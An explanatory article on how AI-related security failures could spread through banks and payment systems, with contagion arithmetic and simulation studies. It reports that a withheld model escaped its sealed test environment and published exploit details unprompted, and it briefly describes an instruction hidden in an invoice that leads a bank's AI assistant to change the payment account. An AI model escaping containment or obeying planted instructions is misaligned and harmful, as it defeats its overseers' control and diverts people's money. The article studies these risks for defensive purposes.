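# Systemic Risk from AI Security Failures in Financial and Other Institutions, and AI Security as Infrastructure

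## What makes a security failure systemic

Systemic risk from AI security failures is the possibility that an attack, break-in or malfunction involving AI disrupts enough banks, payment systems or other essential institutions, or a single one central enough, to harm the wider economy. Banks run much of the same software and rent computing power from the same few companies, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. AI has also cut the time an attacker needs to find and exploit a flaw. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England warned of this danger in 2026, the Bank most recently on 26 November, as Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

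IMF staff Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI threatens financial stability less by creating new kinds of attack than by letting familiar kinds reach more targets, sooner and at the same time. If they are right, much of the danger lies in how institutions depend on one another, and most of those dependencies predate AI.

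### Three kinds of AI security failure

"AI security" covers both protecting institutions from attacks carried out with AI and protecting AI systems themselves from attack or misbehaviour. A bank can suffer any one of these three kinds of failure without the others.

Attackers can use AI against an institution that uses no AI itself. For example, a criminal group could direct a model to attack a mid-sized bank's remote-access software. The model could find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and move from an employee's laptop to the computers that send payments. Attackers will increasingly hand tasks like these to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's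 financial system as a whole, expects the lower cost to bring in attackers who previously could not have carried out such advanced attacks.

Attackers can also compromise an AI system that an institution relies on. For example, if a bank's AI assistant reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments, an attacker could get it to change the account number by hiding an instruction in an invoice. An attacker could also break into the company that supplies the model and gain a route into every bank that rents it.

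An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with limited human direction, can also do damage that nobody asked for. For example, a bank might tell an agent to clear a backlog of failed payments, and the agent might mistake slow confirmations for failures and send the whole batch again. Ordinary software has caused a similar problem. In June 2016, a glitch at a major European bank booked all its customers' payments twice, at the start of the month when rent and electricity bills go out, and left many of them with negative balances, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020). Unlike ordinary software, an agent picks its own steps, so its operators cannot list beforehand all the ways it might go wrong. Adrian and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from general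 release, got out of its sealed environment, reached the internet and, without instruction, published details of an exploit on public websites. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen inside a bank or what it would cost.

Keeping the three apart matters because evidence about one is often weak evidence about another. Most of the official concern in 2026 has been about people using AI to attack. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), for instance, defines frontier models by their capacity to affect cyber operations, though it also notes that institutions find it hard to keep track of where they use AI. A bank may not know at first which kind of failure it has, because an agent obeying a hidden instruction can leave much the same traces as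 one that has malfunctioned.

### Systemic risk and systematic pressure

The usual international definition of systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production, jobs and trade outside finance. *Systemic Risk*, from the International Association of Deposit Insurers, gives this meaning in its glossary entry. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* attributes the wording to a report that the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 finance ministers. A large theft from a bank, or even the bank's failure, does not meet the definition unless the harm spreads beyond the bank.

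An older definition, from a 2001 report for the G10 countries quoted in the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), counts a loss of confidence as well as a loss of economic value, so a run on a bank that has lost nothing can qualify. It also requires that the event "quite probably" hurt the real economy, whereas the later definition requires only that it might. Under the later definition, almost any large outage carries some systemic risk, which helps explain why official documents use the phrase so freely. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman et al. found no widely accepted definition of "systemic cyber risk" and judged that the high-impact cyber events up to then had proved largely manageable.

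"Systemic" is also easy to confuse with "systematic". In investment theory, systematic risk is the part of an investment's risk that comes from the market as a whole and that diversification cannot remove. In its 2026 analysis of frontier models, the European Systemic Risk Board instead calls risk systematic when attackers hit several institutions independently, and systemic when those attacks together impair the financial system's ability to function.

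Suppose thirty banks suffer unrelated ransomware attacks in the same month. Each spends heavily on rebuilding its computers, and some customers cannot log in for days, but wages still arrive and other banks' cards still work. This is systematic pressure. The harm becomes systemic if the thirty include the banks that handle most of a country's payrolls and the attacks overlap at the end of the month, so that employers cannot pay their staff. The individual attacks could be identical in both cases. The Board worries that the system has stayed stable partly because attacks rarely succeeded or overlapped, and that cheap automated attacks could do both more often.

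### Payment, clearing and settlement

Some institutions matter more than their size suggests. The clearest examples are the systems that all the others use to pay one another and complete their trades, known collectively as financial market infrastructure.

When a pension fund buys £50 million of government bonds from a bank, the trade must be cleared and then settled. Clearing means checking that both sides recorded the same terms and calculating what each owes. For many trades, a central counterparty buys from the seller and sells to the buyer, so that neither has to worry about the other going bust. Settlement is the exchange of the bonds for the money. A payment system moves the money between the accounts of the two sides' banks. Payment systems also carry wages, rents and card purchases, which is why ordinary people notice within minutes when one stops.

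A security failure is more likely to be systemic when the institution it hits has no ready substitute. A company can move its account to another bank, but it can't switch settlement systems in the same way. A settlement system is valuable because everyone else already uses it, it holds the record of who owns what, and the law treats its entries as final. A replacement would need all of that from the start. Reforms after the 2008 financial crisis increased this dependence by sending more business through central counterparties. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee credits these infrastructures with reducing many risks, but notes that disruption to them can have systemic effects because of their central position. Where substitutes exist, the effects can be much milder. When ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, a US broker-dealer that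 cleared government bond trades, in November 2023, the market suffered some disruption, but traders had several other routes.

A bank is solvent if what it owns is worth more than what it owes, and liquid if it can pay what falls due today. When payments stop, a solvent bank can become illiquid within an afternoon. For example, Bank A expects £2 billion from Bank B at noon and plans to use it for its own payments at one o'clock, which is roughly how banks manage their cash every working day. If an attack stops B from sending the money, A has lost nothing and is still solvent, but it is £2 billion short. It must draw on its reserves, borrow, or pay late and pass the problem to Bank C.

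A central bank can often fix a shortage of this sort by lending, but losses are harder to fix. If A has to sell bonds quickly at poor prices, or if attackers have destroyed its records of who owes it money, the shortage can become insolvency. The European Systemic Risk Board described this route in 2020, in which an outage leads to a liquidity crisis that can turn systemic if, for example, people expect very large losses.

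### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can take advantage of. An exploit is a program or technique for doing so. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who have installed it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or that attackers use before a patch exists, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. Statistics use the term slightly differently. The "zero-day rate" that Adrian and colleagues chart is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers used on or before the day of public disclosure, so it can include a flaw patched earlier that day. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from public disclosure to the first confirmed attack.

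Researchers who find a serious software flaw customarily tell the maker privately and wait, usually 90 days, before publishing it, so that the maker can write and distribute a patch. This custom is voluntary, and criminals ignore it. Defenders used to have more time after publication, because experts needed days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The European Systemic Risk Board now estimates that this takes minutes or hours with a frontier model. Patches also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

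A bank cannot install every patch as soon as it arrives. Its staff have to rule out false alarms, find which systems contain the flaw, test the fix and put it into live use without breaking anything. If too many critical flaws appear at once, the Board warned, the bank must either leave some open or cut the testing, and a badly tested patch can cause an outage even without an attack. AI also helps defenders work faster. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats the balance between attackers and defenders as unsettled, because it depends on how much further the models improve, how soon malicious users get access to them and how quickly firms change their habits.

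### A test for systemic events

Speed alone does not make an attack systemic. Most break-ins, even expensive ones, stay the problem of the company that suffered them. A failure becomes a systemic event when three conditions hold together:

1. The shock reaches many institutions at once, or one that nobody can replace.
2. Nobody can restore the affected service in time.
3. Funding, markets or confidence amplify the damage.

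The test condenses the European Systemic Risk Board's 2020 model. The model starts with the context (attackers, weaknesses and defences), moves through shock and amplification, and ends when the system can no longer absorb the disruption.

Institutions can meet the first condition through common-mode failure, in which many fail together because they share the component that failed. Concentration, the dependence of many institutions on a few providers that are hard to replace, makes common-mode failure more likely. So does a short time-to-exploit, because more institutions are still unpatched when the attack comes. Engineers try to limit the "blast radius", the most damage one breach can do before someone contains it, by isolating parts of a network from each other.

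What counts as "in time" depends on the service. In Britain, the Financial Policy Committee has said that the system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption. As of March 2024 it had set no such deadline for other vital services. The ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, is called operational resilience, and it is harder to achieve when the data are wrong than when the machines are off. After an accidental storage failure, one European bank switched to its backup site and found that the backups were out of date. It halted all operations for just under two days while it reconciled the records. The Board considers the deliberate destruction, encryption or alteration of records of value the main threat, because restarting the systems does not establish who owned what.

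The third condition turns a technical problem into a financial one. Banks short of incoming payments stop lending to each other. Investors sell the same assets at the same time, which pushes prices down. Depositors leave a healthy bank because it might have the same flaw as one in the news. The Bank of England thinks a loss of confidence is the most likely way for an operational failure to cause financial instability, because staff can process payments by hand or find other funding but cannot easily restore trust.

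The conditions are not fully independent. A week-long outage of a national payment system would hurt households directly, even without a panic, and would very likely bring a funding squeeze too. But the test is still demanding. In 2020, the European Systemic Risk Board knew of no cyber incident that had been systemic for finance, and in March 2024 the Bank of England knew of no operational incident in British finance that had led to instability.

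The same test applies to hospitals, governments and utilities, with some changes to the third condition. A hospital that loses its computers may have minutes or hours to respond, and diverted ambulances amplify the shock by filling nearby hospitals. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected about 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Britain's National Health Service lost the use of some computers and MRI scanners. The shock was wide but stopped short of a systemic event because a researcher found a "kill switch" in the code within days and owners patched the machines that were still uninfected.

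NotPetya, a month later, came closer to causing a systemic crisis. It spread through an update to M.E.doc, a program with around 400,000 users in Ukraine, disrupted banks and ministries there, and disabled one large Ukrainian bank's network in under a minute. The shipping company Maersk, which had 15 to 20 per cent of its market, seems to have recovered its data only because a single server was offline by chance. The Board concluded that a few such circumstances had kept the episode from becoming a systemic crisis, so it was partly luck that no cyber incident had caused one by 2020.

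The failure can also start outside finance, at a utility. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that disruption in energy or telecoms could quickly spread to financial firms. An attacker could then meet the first condition without attacking a bank directly.

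## The paths by which an AI security failure could spread

Cyberattacks on banks have usually stayed local, partly because a sophisticated attack takes skilled people weeks of work, which limits how many banks they can attack. Adrian and colleagues think AI is removing this limit, and that the danger comes more from attacks at scale on shared technology than from new kinds of attack. An attacker who works fast enough can use one flaw against many banks before any of them has fixed it.

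*A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), puts the computing cost of a complete attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These are costs per attempt, and in simulated attacks even the best models took over the whole network only some of the time. But a gang with the money for one attempt can probably afford to try twenty times.

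Shared technology also helps defenders, because a maker that fixes a shared flaw protects every customer who installs the fix. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. The IMF staff infer that attackers will hit many banks at once because attacks are getting faster and banks share technology. Their claim therefore depends on whether attackers exploit a shared flaw before banks install the fix. Several other things would have to go wrong for such an attack to become a financial crisis.

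### A flaw in shared software

Suppose thirty banks use the same open-source program to read files that customers send them. An attacker's model finds a flaw in the program, writes an exploit and searches the internet for machines running the program. Over a weekend, the attacker breaks into a dozen of the banks and moves from their file servers to the computers that send payments. On Monday morning, the attacker disables all of those computers. The European Systemic Risk Board expects the reach of such an attack to depend on the flawed product's market share.

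The hard part for the attacker is getting from the file server to the payment system. All the banks have the same flaw, but their network layouts, passwords and payment software differ, so an attacker who easily gets into a dozen banks could still have to find a separate route through each one. AI is making that work quicker as well. Adrian and colleagues cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they entered, 65 per cent less than the year before. That figure measures how soon intruders start moving, and is weak evidence of how often they reach anything that could stop a bank from making payments.

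A shared weakness is dangerous even if it leaves the average number of break-ins unchanged. Take twenty banks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a breach in any month. If the breaches are independent, the number of banks breached follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of five or more in the same month is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k), summed from k = 5 to 20, ≈ 0.0000014

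That is about 1.4 in a million, or one such month in roughly 60,000 years.

Now suppose half of each bank's risk comes from one provider that all twenty share. Each month, an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting in through the provider and breaching every bank, and each bank has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a breach of its own. The chance of five or more breaches in the same month rises to about 1 in 200, or one such month in 17 years. That is more than 3,000 times the earlier chance, though the expected number of breaches is still one every five months.

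The second system would also look safer most of the time. With independent risks, about 82 per cent of months pass without any breach. With the shared provider, about 90 per cent do, because many of the breaches happen together in the rare months when the provider fails. A supervisor who watched the second system for five years would have roughly a three in four chance of never seeing the provider fail. Five years without a provider failure is therefore weak evidence against this kind of risk.

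The arithmetic is crude because it counts every failure at the provider as a breach of all twenty banks and leaves out the loans and trades between banks that formal network models include.

### A cloud or AI provider that many banks rent from

A bank can patch or switch off its own copy of a flawed program, but if its cloud provider fails, it mostly has to wait. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, writes that technical faults, cyberattacks or geopolitics could cut many institutions off from a critical provider at the same time.

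For example, an attacker could disable the service that checks passwords at a large cloud company. Staff and programs at banks that run their payment software there would be unable to log in. These banks would stop sending payments, and the banks expecting that money would run short of cash by the afternoon. Milliken and Seers reported that the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google in November 2026 as a reason not to depend on a single provider of critical software.

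A bank that buys AI models from two suppliers could still lose both in a single cloud outage. AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies, as the European Systemic Risk Board noted in its June warning, and both suppliers may rent from the same one.

A government can also cut off customers' access to a provider's models. In July the European Systemic Risk Board reported that Anthropic had suspended all customers' access to its latest models with advanced cyber capabilities, citing US export controls. The banks among them lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, which is inconvenient but does not interrupt payments such as wages. The same suspension would do more harm if banks were using the model to approve payments.

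The failure of an AI provider may disrupt a firm without stopping its most critical services. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a firm that rents one frontier model for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the checking of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the model failed. Its call centre would be busy and new accounts would take longer to open, but payments would continue if they run on older software. A cloud failure is probably more dangerous for now, because it can take down the payment software itself.

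### A model that keeps working but gives wrong answers

An outage is at least easy to notice. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, is more concerned with "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. This can happen when the customers change or when the supplier alters the underlying model without telling anyone. An attacker who could tamper with the model would want the same effect.

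Suppose several banks rent the same model to spot suspicious payments, and after an update it stops flagging transfers to newly opened accounts. The banks' monitoring detects no problem. Criminals discover the flaw and move stolen money through new accounts, and the banks find out weeks later from their customers. If the model instead blocked legitimate payments, the banks would find out much sooner because people would complain.

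Credit decisions could go wrong more slowly. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers, whom its model scores inaccurately because they differ from the people in its training data. The loans look fine until borrowers start missing payments, by which time the lender may have made many more. If several lenders rented that model, they could all have lent too cheaply to the same sort of borrower and would discover their losses at about the same time. British regulators require firms to set a limit on the disruption that each important service can tolerate. If a firm sets that limit only in hours of downtime, a model that keeps running but produces wrong scores would not breach it.

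This chain occurs only if the same error appears at many banks and stays hidden until the losses are large. Banks often set their own thresholds and keep their own rules alongside a rented model, so the errors may differ between banks. A rise in fraud or missed payments also eventually shows up in ordinary accounts. Shelby's cases are stylised examples of how the failure could work, and they don't establish that it has happened.

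They also qualify the IMF staff's claim, because common technology still spreads the damage here but the attacker's speed hardly matters. A model that drifted slowly might do more harm than one that failed suddenly.

### More patches than a bank can test

Banks have been able to patch at a measured pace because disclosure periods and the time it takes to write exploits protected them. The European Systemic Risk Board calls these delays "defensive time buffers" and thinks frontier models are destroying them. It estimates that the time between the first use of an exploit and fully automated mass attacks is shrinking from weeks to hours.

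The Board also describes "unpatchable time windows", which occur when an attacker can work out the flaw from a new patch and exploit it faster than a bank can test and install the patch. The bank is then exposed even if its staff make no mistakes. The usual advice to patch promptly does not close this gap, because the gap opens when the patch is released.

A high volume of patches makes the problem worse. If a bank receives 60 critical patches a month and its staff can test only 40, the backlog grows by 20 a month, reaching 120 after six months and 240 after a year. If the staff test patches in the order they arrive, one that arrives at the end of the year waits six months, while attackers may need only hours to exploit the flaw it fixes. Even a temporary surge can cause delays long after it ends. If arrivals fall to 30 a month after the first six months, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a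 month and takes another year to clear.

The numbers in the example are invented, but critical vulnerabilities are being published more often. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about 10 new ones a day worldwide in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Twenty a day is about 600 a month, so a bank that ran a tenth of the affected products would face about 60 a month, as in the example. The later count covers only about seven weeks, and Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

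The bank then has to cut its testing or leave known flaws open. Testing all 60 patches with the same staff would give each a third less time. Banks now deal with the most dangerous flaws first. But the European Systemic Risk Board points out that ranking flaws also takes staff time, and that an attacker can chain several minor flaws into a serious one, so leaving low-ranked flaws open is also risky.

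A rich bank can also hire people to fix its security flaws. Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors and spent hundreds of millions of dollars fixing flaws that Mythos had found, according to SC Media's *AI security tool exposes thousands of vulnerabilities, costing banks millions*. Small banks cannot do this, and the Board expects the burden to fall hardest on them because many security costs are about the same whatever a bank's size.

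Regulators require banks to test changes before making them, which makes the Board's dilemma between patching fast and testing properly harder to resolve. The dilemma becomes a systemic problem when many banks make the same choice. If they all rush to install the same supplier's faulty patch in the same week, their systems fail together without any attacker, much as those of CrowdStrike's customers did in July 2024. If they all wait, one exploit works against all of them.

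A backlog of 240 patches need not lead to 240 break-ins, because attackers have historically used only a small share of published flaws, and many flaws are on machines that outsiders cannot reach. This chain of events depends on exploits becoming so much easier to produce that attackers use a considerably larger share. The risk might also decline with time. The Financial Stability Board expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but it warned in June that those gains would arrive gradually over the next few years, with elevated risk in the meantime. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Board, has also warned that faster patching could create new operational problems if testing and recovery cannot adapt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

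### Fraud and false information

AI makes it cheap to imitate a voice, invent a customer or write a plausible news story. Most of the resulting frauds each harm a single victim. If a criminal clones a finance director's voice and persuades a clerk to send £2 million, the company loses money, but the payment system still works normally.

Adrian and colleagues see two ways the harm could spread. First, fraud could become so common that people stop trusting payments. Banks might then hold every large transfer until someone confirmed it by telephone, which would slow down honest business too. Second, false stories could move markets that are already nervous. Some investment funds use AI to read the news and trade on it within moments, and Adrian thinks future crashes may come from many such systems reacting to the same information at the same time. If a forged announcement of a bank's insolvency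 fooled several of them, they could sell the bank's shares before it could deny the story.

A false story about a bank would usually have too brief an effect to cause a crisis, because the bank would deny it and other investors would buy the cheap shares, so the price would recover. A lie is harder to correct when it fits something customers can see for themselves. If a bank's app is down, a rumour that hackers have emptied its accounts will sound believable for as long as the app stays down. False information therefore seems more dangerous when it adds to a real attack than when it is the start of a crisis.

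### Withdrawals and funding strain

All the paths described so far can lead to a loss of confidence. An attack that hits several institutions at once could disrupt payments, strain liquidity and lead to fire sales (hurried sales of assets at whatever price they will fetch), according to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026).

Suppose attackers shut down one small bank for three days, and customers of a second small bank wonder whether it has the same weakness. The second bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1 billion of cash. If customers move 5 per cent of the deposits, it can pay them from its cash. If they move 20 per cent, it has to find another £1 billion by borrowing or selling bonds. If a dozen similar banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price falls and they all make losses, even though none of them was attacked.

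The European Systemic Risk Board also describes a slower version, in which customers of small banks move their money to large ones that look better defended. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives more customers away. Most of the deposits stay in the banking system, but the large banks hold more of them, so a later failure at one of those banks would do more damage.

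How far a failure spreads depends heavily on whether people withdraw their money from banks that are still working. Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to withdraw. Companies and other lenders to a bank often have far more money there than the insurance covers, and they can move it with one instruction, so a damaging run would probably start with them. An outage can delay a run, because nobody can transfer money out of a bank whose systems are off. The withdrawals would come when service returned, which gives the authorities some time to prepare.

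### Finance, energy, telecoms and health

Adrian and colleagues point out that the digital infrastructure banks share may also support much of the wider economy. One flaw could therefore hit a bank, a hospital and an electricity company on the same day, without the trouble spreading from one to another. They would then compete for the same few outside specialists to fix the flaw.

Failures can also spread between sectors. If an attack cuts the power, mobile phone masts run on batteries for a while and then shut down. Card readers that rely on them stop working, and customers stop receiving the text messages that banks send to confirm payments. Within a day, shops may be taking only cash, even though every bank's computers are running on generators.

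Trouble that begins in finance usually spreads more slowly. A hospital that cannot pay its suppliers on Tuesday will still get its deliveries on Wednesday, because suppliers commonly deliver first and bill later. But after two weeks without payment, smaller suppliers might have no money for wages or fuel. Whether the harm spreads this way depends on how long the outage lasts. The evidence for this path is thin. The European Systemic Risk Board cites the strong links between finance and other sectors as a reason for concern, but does not estimate how much damage would cross them.

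### What could stop the spread

**Segmentation**, the isolation of parts of a network from each other, can interrupt the spread of an attack through shared software where it is easiest to stop, but it has to work very well. In the example of twenty banks with a shared provider, if each bank's internal barriers independently stop half the attacks that come through the provider, the chance of five or more breaches stays close to 1 in 200, because such an attack still breaches ten banks on average. If the barriers stop nine in ten, the chance drops to about 1 in 4,000. Even that assumes that the barriers fail independently, which they may not if the banks bought them from the same security company. Intruders can also get past the barriers by using the same access routes as staff. In the CrowdStrike data that Adrian and colleagues cite, the vast majority of intrusions involved no malicious software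 and moved along authorised routes.

Banks can also spread disruption by switching off their own systems. Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in December 2026 that the bank does this at the first sign of trouble because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours (PYMNTS, *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks*, 2026). This is sensible for one bank, but if a shared flaw sets off alarms at twenty banks on the same morning and they all shut systems down, payments stop before the attackers have reached any payment system.

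**Bespoke systems**, which a bank or its supplier built for one purpose, are harder to attack at scale because an attacker must study each one separately. In May 2026, the IMF counted closed, industry-specific software among the things still holding attackers back, but expected this protection to erode quickly. Adrian and colleagues add that AI can find flaws in old code written in languages that few human attackers know. They also note that small suppliers of bespoke software, on which banks in poorer countries rely more, can be slow to patch it. A bespoke design gives less protection to a settlement system that has no substitute, because an attacker who wants to stop a country's payments may need to study only that system.

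Using different software versions also limits how many banks one flaw can reach, but it makes smaller failures more likely. Suppose the shared provider runs two versions with no code in common, each serving ten banks and each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a breach in any month. Compared with running a single version, the monthly chance of losing all twenty banks through the provider falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. But the chance of losing at least ten doubles to about 1 in 100, because either version can fail. Two versions are therefore safer than one only if the system can survive the loss of ten banks.

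**Manual fallback** means doing the work by hand, which helps only if staff still can. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only in a document is not a control. Staff have to be available, know how to do the job without the AI, and practise often enough to stay good at it. A bank that replaced its fraud team with a model three years ago probably meets none of these conditions. Even where staff remain, capacity is limited. Forty clerks who each enter 20 payments an hour can process 6,400 in an eight-hour day, about 6 per cent of the total at a bank that sends 100,000. That might cover the most urgent payments if the bank has decided beforehand which they are. Manual fallback also does nothing about a silently degraded model until somebody notices the problem.

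**Central bank lending** is the strongest way to slow withdrawals, because a central bank can create as much of its own currency as solvent banks need. But a loan cannot restart a bank's computers. The central bank also needs a working system to send the money, and reliable records of what the borrower owns, because it normally lends against collateral, which it can keep if the borrower does not repay. If the attack has corrupted those records or stopped the central bank's own payment system, the central bank may be unable to get the money to the bank in time, even if it is willing to lend.

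## Models and simulations of contagion

Researchers use contagion models to estimate how far a failure would spread through a banking system. The answer depends on details that differ between systems, such as how much money each bank expects to receive in a day, how much cash it holds and which suppliers it shares with other banks. Researchers specify the institutions, the links between them (payments, loans or shared suppliers), which institution fails first and how the others respond. They also set a threshold for counting an institution as harmed, such as a certain fall in a bank's cash. The model then calculates the number and size of the institutions harmed. Because the first failure is an input, these models cannot predict how often one will happen.

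### A day without payments from one large bank

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) present the best-known model of a cyberattack spreading through American banks. They call their study a "pre-mortem" because they wanted to trace the damage before an attack happened. The model uses 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. Five banks sent close to half of it.

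Eisenbach and colleagues assume that an attacked bank can receive payments but cannot send any for a whole day. Fedwire makes a payment when the sender's instruction arrives, so money would keep flowing into the attacked bank's account even if its computers were down, making the bank a "liquidity black hole". The economists then recalculate how much money every other bank would have had at the end of the day without the attacked bank's payments.

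In the study, a bank counts as impaired if its reserves, the money it keeps at the central bank, end the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. Suppose a bank usually holds $10 billion, with a standard deviation (a measure of normal daily variation) of $1 billion, so its threshold is $8 billion. If it would have ended the day with $9.5 billion but $2 billion from the attacked bank never arrived, it ends with $7.5 billion and counts as impaired.

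An attack on one of the five most active banks impairs only 6 per cent of institutions on average, but those institutions hold about 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The share of assets is much higher because the largest banks send so much of their money to each other. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31 per cent of the network. The 38 and 31 per cent figures are averages over days. According to the earlier version, an attacker who knew the worst day to strike would do about 63 per cent more damage than on an average day.

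The "impaired" bank in the example still has $7.5 billion and may well be able to make all its payments. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe how much each bank needs. They chose the threshold because it is simple and adjusts to what is normal for each bank. The 38 per cent is therefore best read as the share of the banking system that would be unusually short of cash that evening. Some of those banks might be in serious trouble, but the model doesn't identify which.

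In a second scenario, banks that receive too little money stop their own payments. The impact on the network is only about 1 per cent larger, partly because a bank that stops paying protects its own reserves while reducing those of other banks. The greater harm comes from the payments banks don't make, which can exceed two and a half times the daily output of the US economy.

Two further tests are closer to what officials fear from AI. In one, all banks that rely on the same service provider stop making payments at the same time. When the provider has several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding 60 per cent of assets become impaired on average. That figure appears to include the clients themselves, which the model treats as impaired from the start, so it partly reflects which banks use the provider.

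In the other test, Eisenbach and colleagues looked for groups of small banks that could impair at least one of the largest institutions if they all failed to pay it on the same day. Among domestic banks with less than $10 billion in assets, they found such a group on 9 per cent of days. When they added the US branches of foreign banks of that size, the figure rose to 72 per cent. This matters because cheap automated attacks would probably succeed most often against small banks. But a shared flaw would hit whichever banks had it, and these might not be the ones that owed a large bank money that day.

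If the attack continues, the other banks' total shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth. A one-day attack seems to create more a shortage of cash than a threat to solvency. Even if the missing payments never came, 95 per cent of the impaired banks would lose no more than about 37 per cent of their tier-1 capital, the main buffer against losses.

### Estimates for other years and countries

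The same economists repeated the exercise for 2020 in *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025). They estimate that an attack on a top-five bank would have impaired about 40 per cent of the network on average that year, and about 60 per cent at the peak in early March, when the pandemic hit financial markets. These percentages weight banks by payments instead of assets, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 38 per cent. The rise within the year is more informative. Frightened investors trade more, so banks send more payments and are less able to absorb a missing one. The estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, as the Federal Reserve put large amounts of money into the markets.

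Heijmans and van der Woerd, in *A liquidity black hole*, simulated bank outages using 2022 data from TARGET2, then the euro area's system for large payments, and found that the effects depend heavily on the time of day. If one of the largest banks has an outage at the start of the day, it can hold back several billion euros within 30 minutes and leave more than a hundred other banks waiting for payments. An outage starting at 9 a.m. could reach the highest of the study's three risk levels by noon, while one starting at 3 p.m. might reach only the middle level, because the bank would already have sent most of its important payments.

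Simulations with Finnish data give a more reassuring result. Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam (2025), in *Using Simulations for Cyber Stress Testing Exercises*, ran real payments from February 2024 through a simulation of the euro area's settlement rules. When the largest bank could not send payments for the last four hours of the day, an average of €191 million went unpaid. When a shared provider's failure stopped the five largest banks from sending payments, the figure was €2.7 billion, about 14 times as much. In both cases, nearly all the unpaid money was due from the affected banks. The other banks had enough in their accounts to keep paying.

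The American and Finnish results conflict less than they first appear to. In the main American scenario, Eisenbach and colleagues assume that the other banks go on paying and look at how little money they have left. Khiaonarong and colleagues test whether the other banks could go on paying, and find that they could. But their outage lasts only an afternoon, and the Dutch work suggests that afternoon outages are the mildest. They also find that a ten-hour failure of the central payment system itself leaves no more payments unsettled than a normal day. That result depends on their assumption that the system comes back the same evening and stays open until midnight to clear the queue.

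A real case gives some support to the idea that banks can absorb the initial shock. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) examined an attack on a technology provider to US banks and found that the banks' own adjustments had prevented a third round of effects.

### A compromised AI vendor

None of the simulations above involves AI, but *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on a company that supplies AI to banks and follows the damage through 60 such vendors and 220 banks. All of the data are synthetic, drawn by a computer program from chosen probability distributions. The largest invented vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells financial-crime software to banks, and so has a commercial interest in how banks and their supervisors think about AI vendors.

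The model moves forward one day at a time, in three steps. First, infected vendors infect others. If n infected vendors each share at least one bank with a healthy vendor, the healthy one becomes infected that day with probability

1 − (1 − α)^n, where α = 0.10

With five infected neighbours, the chance is 41 per cent. An infected vendor has an 18 per cent chance of recovering each day, which represents the release of a patch.

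Second, infected vendors impair banks. Each day, an infected vendor damages a given customer with probability

h = β × (s / A) × (0.5 + d), where β = 6

A is the bank's assets, d is its dependence on AI on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is its exposure to the vendor, presumably measured in dollars. Leytes describes s as a fraction of the bank's AI-driven operations, but dividing a fraction by hundreds of billions of dollars would make large banks almost immune. For a bank with $200 billion of assets, $10 billion of exposure and a dependence of 0.5, h is 30 per cent. When damage occurs, the bank's impairment, also on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by between 0.10 and 0.35.

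Third, impaired banks harm the banks that have lent to them. Once a borrower's impairment reaches 0.40, each lender takes a loss of

loan × 0.55 × impairment

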